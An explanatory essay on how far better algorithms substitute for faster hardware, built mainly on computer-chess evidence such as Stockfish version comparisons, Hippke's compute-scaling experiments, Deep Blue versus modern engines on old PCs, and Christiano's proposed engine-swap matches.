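# Trading better algorithms for faster hardware: the evidence from chess and factoring

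## What does it mean to trade algorithms for hardware?

How long a computer takes to do a job depends on the machine and on the algorithm, the step-by-step method the program follows. Since the 1960s, engineers have built processors that carry out far more operations per second, and mathematicians and programmers have found methods that reach the same answer in far fewer operations. To some extent, one kind of improvement can replace the other, so an efficient program on an old machine can do as well as an inefficient program on a new one.

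How far better algorithms and faster hardware can substitute for each other is an empirical question, and computer chess and integer factoring have the longest records. Chess engines, the programs that choose moves, have competed in rated games for decades. Integer factoring is the task of finding the prime numbers whose product is a given whole number, and researchers keep public lists of the largest numbers factored so far. Anyone can check a factoring result by multiplying the factors, whereas a chess engine can be judged only by its results against other players.

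### Pricing a better program in hardware

A comparison of algorithms and hardware needs a fixed task, such as factoring a number of a certain length or playing chess at a certain strength. *Compute* is the amount of calculation a program spends on that task. Depending on the field, people count it in operations, positions searched or processor time. *Algorithmic progress* is a reduction in the compute needed for the same result that comes from better methods or code rather than faster machines. Hernandez and Brown (2020) carried this definition over from classical computer science to AI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*.

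One could also hold the hardware fixed and ask how much better the results get. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies advanced AI, used that wording in 2013 when it announced *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey by Katja Grace, a visiting researcher. But the answer depends on the unit used to measure results. Grace (2013) gives the example of a chess engine that keeps doubling in speed. The number of positions it examines grows exponentially, but its rating on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players predicts their average score, rises only linearly. The same progress looks explosive by the first measure and steady by the second. Compute can at least be measured in the same kind of unit for the old program and the new one.

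The usual procedure is an *equal-performance comparison*, which measures how much compute each program needs to reach a chosen *reference level*, such as a strength of play or a length of number to factor. Suppose program A takes 1,000 seconds to do a task and program B takes 100 seconds on the same machine. A would need a machine ten times faster to match B, so B's *hardware-equivalent gain* over A is ten. If the ratio is ten for jobs of every size, that one number is enough to compare the programs. Memory aside, running B on a slow machine is then equivalent to running A on a machine ten times as fast.

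The ratio between two algorithms' step counts often changes with problem size. Suppose A needs n² steps for a problem of size n and B needs n^1.5, so the ratio is the square root of n. At n = 10,000, A takes 100 million steps and B takes one million, so switching from A to B gives the same speedup as hardware 100 times faster. At n = 1,000,000, the counts are a trillion and a billion, and the same switch matches hardware 1,000 times faster, although B itself has not changed. This is a *scale-dependent gain*, so any single number quoted for it assumes a particular problem size, even if that size isn't stated.

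*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) applied this same ratio of step counts to 110 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for one problem. The share of families that had improved faster than computer hardware was 18 percent at n = 1,000, 30 percent at n = 1 million, and 43 percent at n = 1 billion. For the family of algorithms that find a data point's nearest neighbour, the total gain rises from 15-fold at n = 100 to about 4 million-fold at n = 100 million.

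Formulas like n^1.5 leave out the constant in front. If B actually took 50 × n^1.5 steps, it would be slower than A for every n below 2,500. Sherry and Thompson mention a line of matrix-multiplication methods with constants so large that, as far as they know, nobody has ever implemented them. They could reconstruct the full step counts of the first and last algorithm for 65 percent of the families, and in those they found almost no systematic growth in the constants. They concede that the complicated algorithms they could not reconstruct may well have worse constants.

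Their survey does not cover chess, because it includes only problems with exact, verifiable solutions. A chess engine has no n, so its reference level has to be a strength of play. Only by playing games can we find out whether a better engine's advantage grows with strength as B's advantage grows with n.

### When hardware and algorithms multiply

Writers on AI often combine the two sources of progress in a formula: effective compute = hardware × algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Brown used it for neural networks, programs that learn from data. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two, they estimated that effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold.

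The factor of 25 comes from one modest reference level, while the 300,000 describes the largest runs in the world. Multiplying them is correct only if the factor of 25 also holds for those runs, as in the constant case of the seconds example. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper speculative, though they thought 25 was more likely too low than too high.

With the n^1.5 program, the multiplication no longer works. A machine that performs 100 million steps in the time allowed can run B on a problem of about n = 215,000. A would need about 46 billion steps for that problem, so B's effective compute, counted in A's steps, is 464 times the real amount. On a machine ten times faster, B reaches n = 1,000,000, for which A would need a trillion steps. The tenfold improvement in hardware therefore raises effective compute about 22-fold. The surplus belongs to neither factor alone, because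 it arises when a faster machine lets B solve larger problems, where its advantage over A is greater.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by replacing the single number with a function f(C), the gain at compute C. The new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method with compute C. In the seconds example, f(C) is ten everywhere. In the n^1.5 example, f(C) is the fourth root of C, so a 10,000-fold increase in A's compute makes B's advantage ten times larger.

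Many modellers still use the simple formula. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) use effective compute in *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation. They acknowledge that it reduces algorithmic advances to one dimension and ignores their dependence on scale, but judge it useful enough to build on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also assumes a constant gain in its main model and leaves the size of the scale effect to future work. This seems defensible over a narrow range of scales, but the further a forecast extrapolates, the more it depends on an assumption that nobody has checked at those scales.

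### Swapping the old and the new

Ordinary records of progress compare old software on old machines with new software on new machines, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from software and how much from hardware. A *swap experiment* also runs the old software on the new machines and the new software on the old ones. A commenter on AI researcher Paul Christiano's online post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) described one for chess, which would run an engine from 1997 and one from 2021, each on a PC from 1997 and a PC from 2021.

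Suppose the old machine can perform 100 million steps in the time allowed and the new machine can perform a trillion. The table gives the largest problem that each of the four pairings of toy program and machine can solve.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Program A (old) | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
| Program B (new) | n ≈ 215,000 | n = 100,000,000 |

Reading down a column keeps the machine fixed and isolates the effect of software. B solves problems about 22 times larger than A on the old machine and 100 times larger on the new one. Reading along a row isolates the effect of hardware, which multiplies the size by 100 for A and by 464 for B. Moving from top left to bottom right changes both, as historical progress did, and multiplies the size by 10,000, but that total doesn't show how much is due to each. The other diagonal compares new software on the old machine with old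 software on the new machine. In the toy example, the new machine with old software solves the larger problems, 1,000,000 against 215,000. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, made the same comparison, between a "Team SW" and a "Team HW", for programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true.

Even with all four cells, software's share of the progress may have no single value. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for a third of the 10,000-fold gain if it is upgraded first, and half if the hardware is upgraded first. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a Shapley decomposition for this sort of accounting, which averages over the possible orders. The average is a definite number, but it hides the difference between the orders, which is information about the programs.

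The cells also hold results, not hardware-equivalent gains. To measure those gains, an experimenter has to adjust one program's compute until the two programs' results match. The correct figure for B's gain depends on the level at which they match. It is 100 at A's level on the old machine (n = 10,000) and 10,000 at B's level on the new machine (n = 100 million).

In real software, a gap like this can have another cause. Programmers write and tune a program for the machines they expect people to use, its *native hardware*, and some of their improvements help only on those machines. The part of a gain that comes from such improvements is *adaptation to hardware*. In the example, B's advantage grew on the large machine even though nobody had tuned B for it, so a bigger gain on the newer computer does not by itself prove adaptation. Fichte and colleagues point out that chip designers may also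 design hardware to suit modern algorithms, and they doubt that anyone can completely separate progress in algorithms from progress in hardware.

### Running a program and inventing one

In all of these examples, program B already exists, and the comparison covers only the compute needed to run it. Developing B may also have taken a great deal of compute for test runs, tuning, or training a neural network. An equal-performance comparison leaves out this *development compute*. B might run well on a computer from 1997 even if nobody could have produced it with the computers available then.

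Another commenter on Christiano's post gives an example from the board game Go, without supporting data. KataGo, an open-source program built around a trained neural network, reportedly holds a rank of 5 dan on an online server while running on a single processor core and simulating just one line of play per move. The commenter says older programs cannot reach that rank even on large computing clusters. If so, better software has replaced more than a cluster's worth of hardware at run time. The commenter still credits the advance mainly to new hardware, because training such a network on twenty-year-old machines would have been implausible. Both claims can be true, since the first concerns the hardware needed to play and the second concerns the hardware needed to train the network.

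Christiano asked experimenters to leave out opening books, tables of solved endgames and learned rules of thumb if making them took more compute than the old engine's developers could have used, or at least to measure their influence. He thought counting them could greatly overstate what human research achieves. Hernandez and Brown's figures have the same limit, because they count the final training run and not all the compute used in development. Gundlach and colleagues add a reason to expect the compute used to develop a method to be linked to the compute used to run it. A method that works well only at large scale may look mediocre in a small trial, so researchers with small machines could pass it over.

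The distinction matters for what forecasters call a *hardware overhang*, a situation in which existing machines could already do a task but nobody has found the algorithm for it. Large savings at run time make an overhang possible, but they don't show how soon someone will find the algorithm, or whether finding it takes a bigger computer than running it.

### Why forecasters took up the subject

If the most capable minds are one day software, they may improve as quickly as their algorithms do. MIRI wanted to know what that improvement would look like, and Grace surveyed the history of ordinary algorithms as a reasonable place to start. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably became twice as good in six months to five years, one might expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the improvement of AI, to take about that long. She also cared whether progress was smooth,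 since large sudden jumps would let one group pull far ahead of the rest.

Her six domains were satisfiability solvers, game playing (chess and Go), factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She concluded that in many of them, gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and her very noisy estimates were consistent with hardware supplying about half. She could not separate the two contributions for factoring, so the 50 to 100 percent range is not based on the factoring record, which is one of the two longest.

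This number is rougher than it looks because, where direct tests were missing, Grace subtracted an approximate contribution from hardware from overall progress. That works if a faster machine adds the same amount whichever program runs on it, but the table above shows that it doesn't. Grace called the report "a collection of first glances" and warned that fields with fast progress attract more reports. She suggested, among other further work, acquiring historical programs and running them on modern machines.

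Eight years later, Christiano applied much the same idea to chess in a post. He wanted to know how much software would improve if investment in research rose enormously, for example because AI systems had begun to do the research. Gains that appear only because computers became more powerful are a poor guide to this, since more research alone would not reproduce them. He offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of an experiment with two matches, one on each engine's native hardware, to find out how much of the progress in chess software depended on better hardware in this way.

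## How does a chess engine turn computing power into playing strength?

A chess engine chooses its move by looking ahead. It tries each legal move, each possible reply, and each answer to that reply, then estimates how good the resulting positions are. A faster machine can examine more positions in the same time, and a better program can look equally far ahead while examining fewer positions. Both make the engine play better, but the amount of improvement depends on how deep it was already searching.

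### The tree of moves

The possible continuations of a game form a tree. Each position is a *node*, and each legal move leads from one node to another. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. The engine applies an *evaluation function* at its depth limit, which quickly scores a position without looking further. For decades programmers wrote these functions by hand. The functions counted material (a knight is worth about three pawns and a rook about five) and adjusted the total for factors such as king safety.

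The engine uses the *minimax* rule to work back from these scores to a move. A node where White moves next gets the highest score among its branches, and a node where Black moves next gets the lowest, because each player will pick the branch that is best for them. Evaluation functions make mistakes, especially in the middle of an exchange of pieces. A deeper search helps because it evaluates the position after the exchange.

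The tree of possible chess moves grows very fast with depth. The average position has 35 to 38 legal moves, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. With 36, a search of eight plies ends in 36^8 positions, or about 2.8 trillion. Examining them at a million positions per second would take about a month. The Stockfish project, whose free engine is among the strongest in the world, estimates that plain minimax would reach a depth of only eight or perhaps ten, even at millions of positions per second.

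### Cutting branches

*Alpha-beta pruning* skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose White is considering moves A and B. The engine searches A completely and scores it half a pawn in White's favour. It then turns to B, and the first Black reply it examines wins a knight, so B's score for White is at most about minus three pawns. Black's other replies could only lower that score, so B cannot beat A, and the engine drops B without examining them. It still chooses the same move as full minimax.

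The saving depends on *move ordering*. If the engine had started with B, it would have had no score from A to compare it with. If it had tried one of Black's weaker replies first, it would have had to go on to the next reply. Alpha-beta saves nothing with the worst possible ordering, but if the engine always tried the best move first, an eight-ply search would end in about 2 × 36^4 positions, or 3.4 million instead of 2.8 trillion. In this ideal case, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six on average, the square root of 36.

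An engine can't identify the best move before searching, so it uses rules of thumb to decide which moves to search first. It usually tries captures early. It also searches the whole tree to depth one, then to depth two, and so on (*iterative deepening*), starting each round with the best move from the round before. If each extra level of depth multiplies the work by six, all the earlier rounds together take only about a fifth as much work as the last one.

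Later methods cut more of the tree at the risk of error. *Null-move pruning* lets the side to move pass its turn, which the rules of chess forbid, and then runs a shallower search. If the position is still so good for that side that the opponent would have avoided it, the engine assumes that a real move would do at least as well and abandons the branch. This assumption can fail in *zugzwang*, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. *Late-move reductions* rely on the move ordering. The engine searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest less deeply, and searches a late move again at full depth only if it scores unexpectedly well.

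Unlike alpha-beta, these shortcuts can make the engine miss the best move. At a depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers an average of about 1.5 moves per ply, and the Stockfish project acknowledges that the engine misses some short checkmates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth. Its developers accept this because the engine uses the time saved to search the more promising lines much further.

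### Why better pruning gains more on a faster machine

Suppose a search to depth d visits b^d nodes, where b is the *branching factor*, the number by which each ply multiplies the work. A program that can search N nodes then reaches depth d = ln N / ln b. If an improvement lowers the branching factor to b′, the new program reaches the same depth with b′^d nodes, which equals N^(ln b′ / ln b).

If b = 6 and b′ = 3, the exponent is about 0.613. A search that used to visit a million nodes now visits about 4,800, a reduction of about 210-fold. One that used to visit a billion now visits about 330,000, a reduction of about 3,000-fold. The ratio is 2^d, so it doubles with every ply. Making the code run twice as fast would instead give a factor of two at every depth. The gain from better pruning is therefore scale-dependent, like that of the n^1.5 program earlier.

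This is an illustration, and the real relationship between depth and strength is less neat. But Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's own measurements, shows the same pattern. It lists how many nodes each version needed to reach a given depth from the starting position. Version 10 needed 6.6 times as many as version 17 at depth 20, 21 times as many at depth 30 and 338 times as many at depth 49. At depth 49, the average branching factor is about 1.68 for version 10 and 1.49 for version 17, a small difference per ply that compounds into the 338-fold gap.

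The 338 can't be treated as an equivalent gain in hardware, though, because it comes from a single search by each version, and "depth 49" means something different in each. Version 17 prunes more and may skip moves that version 10 examined.

### What a doubling of compute buys

Elo ratings rest on this formula, in which the difference is the player's rating minus the opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

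A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76 points per game. Over 100 games that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

According to Grace, Levy and Newborn estimated in 1991 that an engine must run six times faster to search one level deeper, which matches the ideal case of alpha-beta. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson had played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra level added about 200 Elo between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. If each level takes six times the compute, 200 points per level is about 77 points per doubling of compute. For historical support, Levy and Newborn pointed to the best programs, which gained 200 points for each level that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace doubts this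 because it would imply roughly zero software progress in those years.

The Belle results are also weaker evidence than they look, because each match had only 20 games. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) showed that the apparent decline in Belle's gains from deeper search was not statistically significant, and neither were similar hints from other programs. By Heinz's formula, a 75 percent score over 20 games is compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 40 to 480 Elo. He therefore ran 14,650 games between copies of the commercial engine Fritz 6, with one copy always searching one ply deeper than the other. The extra ply was worth 169 Elo at depth seven and 84 at depth twelve. He established with 95 percent confidence that the gain shrank, but not exactly how fast.

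Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured how an engine's strength falls as its computing power is reduced. He started with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with a hand-written evaluation, at 3,302 Elo and about 17.5 million nodes per move. He then played the engine against itself with half the thinking time, subtracted the Elo difference, and repeated this twelve times. The first four halvings, a 16-fold cut, lowered its rating by 97 Elo (3,302 to 3,205), while the last four lowered it by 899 (2,802 to 1,903).

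*Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, posted by Laskos on a computer-chess forum, had already reported a similar series for Houdini 3, a leading engine from a few years earlier. The table adds up the steps from both experiments to show how much playing strength is lost with each 16-fold cut in nodes. The first two rows overlap because the Houdini data stop at eight million nodes.

| Nodes per move (approximate) | Elo lost, Stockfish 8 | Elo lost, Houdini 3 |
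|---|---|---|
| 17 million to 1 million | 97 | not tested |
| 8 million to 500,000 | 191 | 365 |
| 1 million to 65,000 | 403 | 541 |
| 65,000 to 4,000 | 899 | 904 |

Houdini's Elo losses rise steadily as compute falls, while Stockfish's vary irregularly, with successive halvings lowering its rating by 35, 108, 67, 53 and 175 points. Sample size probably explains much of this. Laskos played about 1,000 to 5,000 games at each step with Houdini. Hippke, testing Stockfish, played 100 at the top and 1,000 only lower down, so each of his first few figures is weak evidence on its own. The difference between 97 and 899 is far too large to be noise.

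### Is it chess that flattens the curve, or the engine?

All three engines gain less from extra compute the more they already have, partly because stronger players draw more often. In Heinz's experiment, the deeper copy of Fritz lost around 11 percent of its games at nearly every depth, but its wins fell from 56 to 36 percent as draws replaced them. In the Houdini matches, the engine with doubled nodes lost 7 percent of its games at both the lowest and highest node counts, while draws rose from 16 to 64 percent.

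The Stockfish project reports that the draw rate between top engines of similar strength now approaches 100 percent from balanced openings. In its example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, one side is clearly better, yet the Elo formula gives a difference of only about 60 points.

Some of the project's other data can be used to estimate how much draws matter. Its testers played Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14, first with equal time and then with four times as long for the older version. They used two sets of openings, an ordinary one and one that leads to fewer draws because one side starts with an advantage. They also scored the matches by a second measure, which pairs games with colours reversed, ignores tied pairs, and compares how many pairs each engine won. The table shows how much the extra time improved Stockfish 14's result, calculated as the difference between its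 results in the two matches.

| | From 10 seconds per game | From 60 seconds per game |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, ordinary openings | 98 | 52 |
| Elo, lopsided openings | 124 | 76 |
| Pair measure, ordinary openings | 132 | 105 |
| Pair measure, lopsided openings | 145 | 123 |

In ordinary Elo, the value of quadrupled time drops by 46 percent between the short games and the longer ones. It drops by 39 percent with lopsided openings, and by 21 or 15 percent on the pair measure. So more than half of the decline over this range comes from how draws are scored, a feature specific to chess. Blass (2026) suggests in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that engines might gain more from speed in a version of chess without draws, which would be a cleaner test.

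If Laskos's extrapolation is even roughly right, draws become common well before engines reach perfect play. He fitted a curve to the Houdini data, added up the gains from an infinite series of doublings, and estimated that a perfect player would be rated about 4,870 Elo, some 1,700 points above Houdini 3 at a normal tournament pace. The estimate is sensitive to the choice of formula. Another forum member summed a simpler one that Laskos had also proposed and got a limit about 300 points lower.

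But the game can't explain why Stockfish 8 lost 191 Elo where Houdini lost 365. A node is not the same amount of work in both programs, and Hippke's small samples leave room for error, but the gap is wide. Hippke suggested that the way developers test their engines may contribute. They need thousands of games to check each code change, so they mostly use very short ones, of about 30 seconds for Stockfish, even though games in the prestigious tournaments last much longer. An engine tuned on short games may do unusually well with little time and have less to gain from more. Hippke based this on his understanding of the community and had not tested it, and he thought nobody optimises for the very low node counts at the bottom of his table.

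Whatever its cause, the shrinking Elo gain from each doubling of compute affects any estimate of how much compute an old engine needs to match a new one. Suppose the new engine is 160 Elo stronger at every time limit. If a doubling adds 80 Elo, the old engine needs two doublings, or four times the compute, to catch up, but if a doubling adds only 40, it needs four doublings, or 16 times the compute.

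Stockfish 17 and 14 behave much like this. With lopsided openings, version 17 led by 165 Elo in ten-second games and by 164 in sixty-second games. To draw level, version 14 needed about 6 times as long in the shorter games and, the Stockfish project estimates, about 16 times as long in the longer ones. The project extrapolated the second figure, because its testers stopped at eight times as long, where version 17 still led by 46 Elo. A hardware-equivalent gain can thus nearly triple while the difference in Elo stays the same. When it announced version 17, the project told users of version 14 that they could analyse games "at least 6 times faster", which is the figure for short games.

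### From hand-written to neural evaluation

The search methods above work with any evaluation function, and since the late 2010s neural networks have replaced the hand-written ones. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, uses a large network that scores positions much more accurately than a hand-written formula but takes far longer. It needs a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of similar calculations at once, so its search collects positions into batches for the GPU to score together.

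Stockfish instead uses a network that runs on an ordinary processor, called an "efficiently updatable neural network" or NNUE. Most of the network is in a very large first layer, and a chess move changes only a few of that layer's inputs. According to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the engine updates that layer after each move instead of recomputing it, and does most of the arithmetic with low-precision numbers. When the developers switched off the updating in a 2023 version, speed fell from about 1.29 million to 0.70 million nodes per second and the engine lost about 68 Elo.

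NNUE arrived with Stockfish 12 in September 2020 and was the main reason for a gain of about 130 Elo over version 11, according to *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The Computer Chess Index (2026) lists version 12 ahead of version 11 by 168 points in short games, 105 in long ones and 90 in very long ones. The lead could shrink because a better evaluation helps most when there is little time to search, or because longer games are drawn more often. At first the engine kept its hand-written evaluation function for positions where one side was clearly winning, but Stockfish 16.1 removed it in 2024. The project now trains its networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated, and counts of nodes per move don't include the computing power used for this development.

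On a slow machine, the number of positions per second falls much further for a neural engine than for a classical one, because the neural engine depends on parallel hardware. A classical engine's hand-written evaluation is a short list of simple steps, which an old processor also runs one at a time, only more slowly. Leela's network requires a huge number of multiplications for each position, and moving from a GPU to an old processor takes away the parallel arithmetic as well as the clock speed. The network also has a fixed size, so a machine with too little memory can't run it at all. Stockfish's network is small and fast enough to reduce the problem, though it also benefits from modern processor instructions that handle many numbers at once.

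In an earlier post, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke compared Leela with Stockfish 8 at low speeds. Leela can beat classical engines on modern hardware, but he found that its strength fell considerably faster than theirs as hardware slowed, especially without a GPU. He estimated Leela's strength at about 3,000 Elo on a Pentium 200, a 1990s home-computer processor, under tournament conditions. Stockfish 8 reached that level with about half the compute.

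## How much hardware does a better chess engine replace?

Grace estimated that hardware supplied about half of the 50 Elo a year that chess engines gained. She reached this figure by subtraction, so it depends on how many Elo points a doubling of speed is worth.

Grace based one estimate of the gain from doubling processor speed on a change in 2008, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its rating tests to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Programs gained 120 rating points on average. Using a second rating list, Grace estimated that each doubling of the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30, which leaves 0 to 30 for the doubling of speed. Chess forums usually put the gain from doubling speed at 60. If speed doubles every two years, 60 points per doubling would account for 30 of the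 50 points programs gained each year, while 0 to 30 would account for at most 15. Hardware's share could then be anything from zero to 60 percent.

Ratings on equal hardware avoid this problem. Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was rated about 200 points lower than Rybka 4.1 on equivalent machines, so software had clearly improved. But nearly all the progress since 2006 seemed to come in one jump around 2008, with Rybka 3, and Grace did not think the rate would hold over longer periods. The Swedish association added Rybka 3 to its list at the same time as the new computers, so someone reading only that list could have attributed the whole jump to hardware.

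Estimates from long historical records have the same weakness. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers programs from 1957 to 2019 and associates a tenfold increase in computing power with 242 more Elo points. Computing power grew by 38 percent a year, which by that estimate would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points programs gained each year, leaving only about 4 for software. The 242 points probably include some of software's contribution, because the programs with more computing power were mostly also the later ones, which had better methods.

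*Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) describes a more direct test by Bob Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty. In 2010 Hyatt ran the 1995 and 2010 versions of Crafty on the same hardware, and the newer one was 360 Elo stronger. From separate experiments, he estimated that each doubling of hardware speed added about 80 points. He assumed that computers had become 1,000 times faster, which is about ten doublings, or 800 points. Software therefore accounts for roughly a third of the total gain. Hyatt doubted that Crafty had improved by more than 1,100 points overall, but he expected the ratio to hold.

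In the forum thread where Hyatt posted his results, *harware vs software advances*, another participant disputed the 1,000-fold speedup, saying that the old engine Rebel ran only 100 times faster on modern machines. With that figure, hardware's contribution falls to about 530 points and software's share rises to 40 percent. Both calculations assume that each doubling of speed adds 80 points, but the gain from a doubling shrinks greatly as an engine gets more compute.

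### Christiano's two matches

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano divided progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He thought public information was enough to separate the first two, but that the third was hard to measure.

Christiano proposed two matches to measure this third part. In the first, the old engine plays on its native hardware, and the experimenter reduces the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, the new engine plays on its native hardware, and the old engine gets more compute until it catches up. In his hypothetical example, the new engine needs only 1 percent of the old hardware to match the old engine, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new one.

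The first match measures improvement at the task the old engine's developers designed it for. Christiano expected this to understate software progress somewhat, because few people still work on chess for tiny computers. The second match measures that improvement combined with adaptation to hardware. It may also include a gain that depends on scale, like toy program B's, so a gap between the two matches gives only an upper limit on the effect of adaptation.

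Christiano suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old engine, with the hardware and thinking time it had there. He suggested the Stockfish version that had won a recent season of the Top Chess Engine Championship as the new one. On the old hardware, the experimenter could use whichever modern engine did best on a very small computer, as long as it had no more memory than the old machine. He also wanted a third engine as a check, in case one of the two happened to do unusually well against the other.

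He was more worried about memory than Hippke, who reported that changing the size of Stockfish's table of stored positions changed its strength by only a few Elo. A commenter on Christiano's post thought memory mattered more, since modern engines rely on very large tables and older ones were written for machines with little memory. Both could be right if memory matters little on modern machines but a great deal on a computer with only a few megabytes.

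### Kasparov's level on an old PC

Hippke had already run something close to the first match before Christiano asked for it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, the world champion, using 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke asked how small a computer could have beaten Kasparov with modern software. He ran 10,000 simulated matches of Stockfish 8 against slower copies of itself and older engines, then matched the slower settings to old processors by instructions per second.

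Stockfish's rating fell to about 2,850, Kasparov's level, when it was limited to 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a home-computer processor from 1994, runs about 70 million. By this estimate, a desktop PC running Stockfish could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated the hardware overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, with an error of up to two years in the dates.

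A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* replaced instruction counts with reported speeds of Stockfish 8 on old processors. These speeds are a better measure because they include the effects of slow memory and other features of the machine. By the new estimate, Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level in 1997. The PC programs of the time did not reach that level until around 2006, so the overhang was still about ten years.

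Hippke's figures suggest an earlier date than 1997. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions per second. He based his ratings on 22.5 seconds per move, enough time for the Pentium to search about 140,000 positions. His results put Stockfish at 2,977 Elo with 137,000 positions per move, well above Kasparov. Stockfish needs only about 83,000 positions to reach 2,850, and the Pentium can search that many in 13 seconds.

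The date also depends on the engine's thinking time. The table combines Hippke's speeds and ratings for three thinking times, interpolating between his measurements. Only the middle row uses the thinking time he used, and the last row roughly matches the pace of a classical tournament, 40 moves in two hours.

| Time per move | 386, 33 MHz (1989) | Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) |
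|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1,980 | 2,680 | 3,120 |
| 22.5 seconds | 2,550 | 2,980 | 3,250 |
| 3 minutes | 3,000 | 3,210 | above 3,300 |

With five seconds per move, Stockfish 8 passes Kasparov's strength on hardware from between 1995 and 1999. With three minutes, it is already ahead of him on a PC from 1989. Deep Blue won under standard tournament time controls, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, so the last row is the closest to the conditions of that match. A fair estimate of the overhang would give Stockfish 8 and the PC programs of 2006 the same time per move, since the strength of those programs also depends on thinking time. The 17 years between 1989 and 2006 therefore can't simply be taken as the overhang.

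These dates are rough for other reasons too. Hippke warned of errors of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years before 2000. Stockfish 8 might run faster on a 386 if someone rewrote it for that processor, or it might do worse because a 386 had so little memory. Engine ratings come mainly from games against other engines, so a rating of 2,850 on their scale may not represent quite the same strength as Kasparov's 2,850.

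Deep Blue needed far more calculation than any PC could supply. A forum participant quoted by Taylor (2020), in *Sure no one here can beat this simple free smartphone engine!*, guessed that it examined some 20 billion positions per move. Hippke gave Deep Blue a somewhat arbitrary rating of 2,900, which Stockfish 8 reaches with about 100,000 positions, a ratio of 200,000 to one. But this ratio compares only the number of positions searched. Deep Blue's chips examined positions with circuits built for chess, while Stockfish spends many ordinary processor instructions on each one and uses the result to choose carefully where to search next. Stockfish's gain in hardware terms could therefore be much smaller.

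Coding Horror's *Chess* quotes an estimate that matching Deep Blue by brute force in 2006 would have taken 24 computers, each with two dual-core processors. The same article suggests that one machine running Deep Fritz might already have been a match for Deep Blue, because Fritz could look about as far ahead by following only the strongest lines. Nobody could test this by playing the two against each other, because IBM had retired Deep Blue.

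### Eight years of Stockfish

To test the opposite case, old software on new hardware, Hippke needed an old engine that could win or draw some games against a modern one. He first tried Rebel 6, but it lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish 14, so he couldn't measure the gap between them. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), he instead compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021.

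The comparison used two good processors from eight years apart, each costing less than $1,000. Stockfish searched 10 million positions per second on the older one and 78 million on the newer, about eight times as many. With more time to search, version 3 of Stockfish could play as well as version 13, but it needed 32 times as much compute, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Better software therefore replaced more compute than eight years of progress in processors had added.

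Hippke also expressed the result in Elo. Eight times the compute made version 3 stronger by 189 points. Version 13 was stronger than version 3 by 379 points on an independent rating list and by 631 in the Stockfish project's tests, which play versions against each other and tend to exaggerate differences. Since 189 is about half of 379 and 30 percent of 631, he concluded that compute accounted for 30 to 50 percent of progress in computer chess and algorithms for the other 50 to 70 percent.

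This division uses the wrong total. The 379 points come from a list that compares both versions on equal hardware, so software accounts for all of them. The combined progress, from version 3 on the 2013 processor to version 13 on the 2021 processor, is 379 plus 189, or 568 points. Hardware's share is 189/568, about a third, or 23 percent if the software gain is 631 points instead of 379. Hippke did not make this calculation, and its weakness is that it assumes version 13's lead is the same on both processors.

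Counting doublings of compute gives a similar answer without adding ratings from different sources. The better engine was equivalent to a factor of 32 in compute, or five doublings, and faster hardware supplied a factor of eight, or three doublings. Hardware therefore accounted for three of the eight doublings, or 38 percent.

The matches also give a reason to distrust the 631-point gap. If version 3 gained 189 points from the first three doublings, or 63 from each, it would have to gain 221 from each of the next two to close that gap. A gap of 379 would still require 95 from each. That increase would be odd, since returns normally shrink, but Hippke's samples were small enough for an error of that size.

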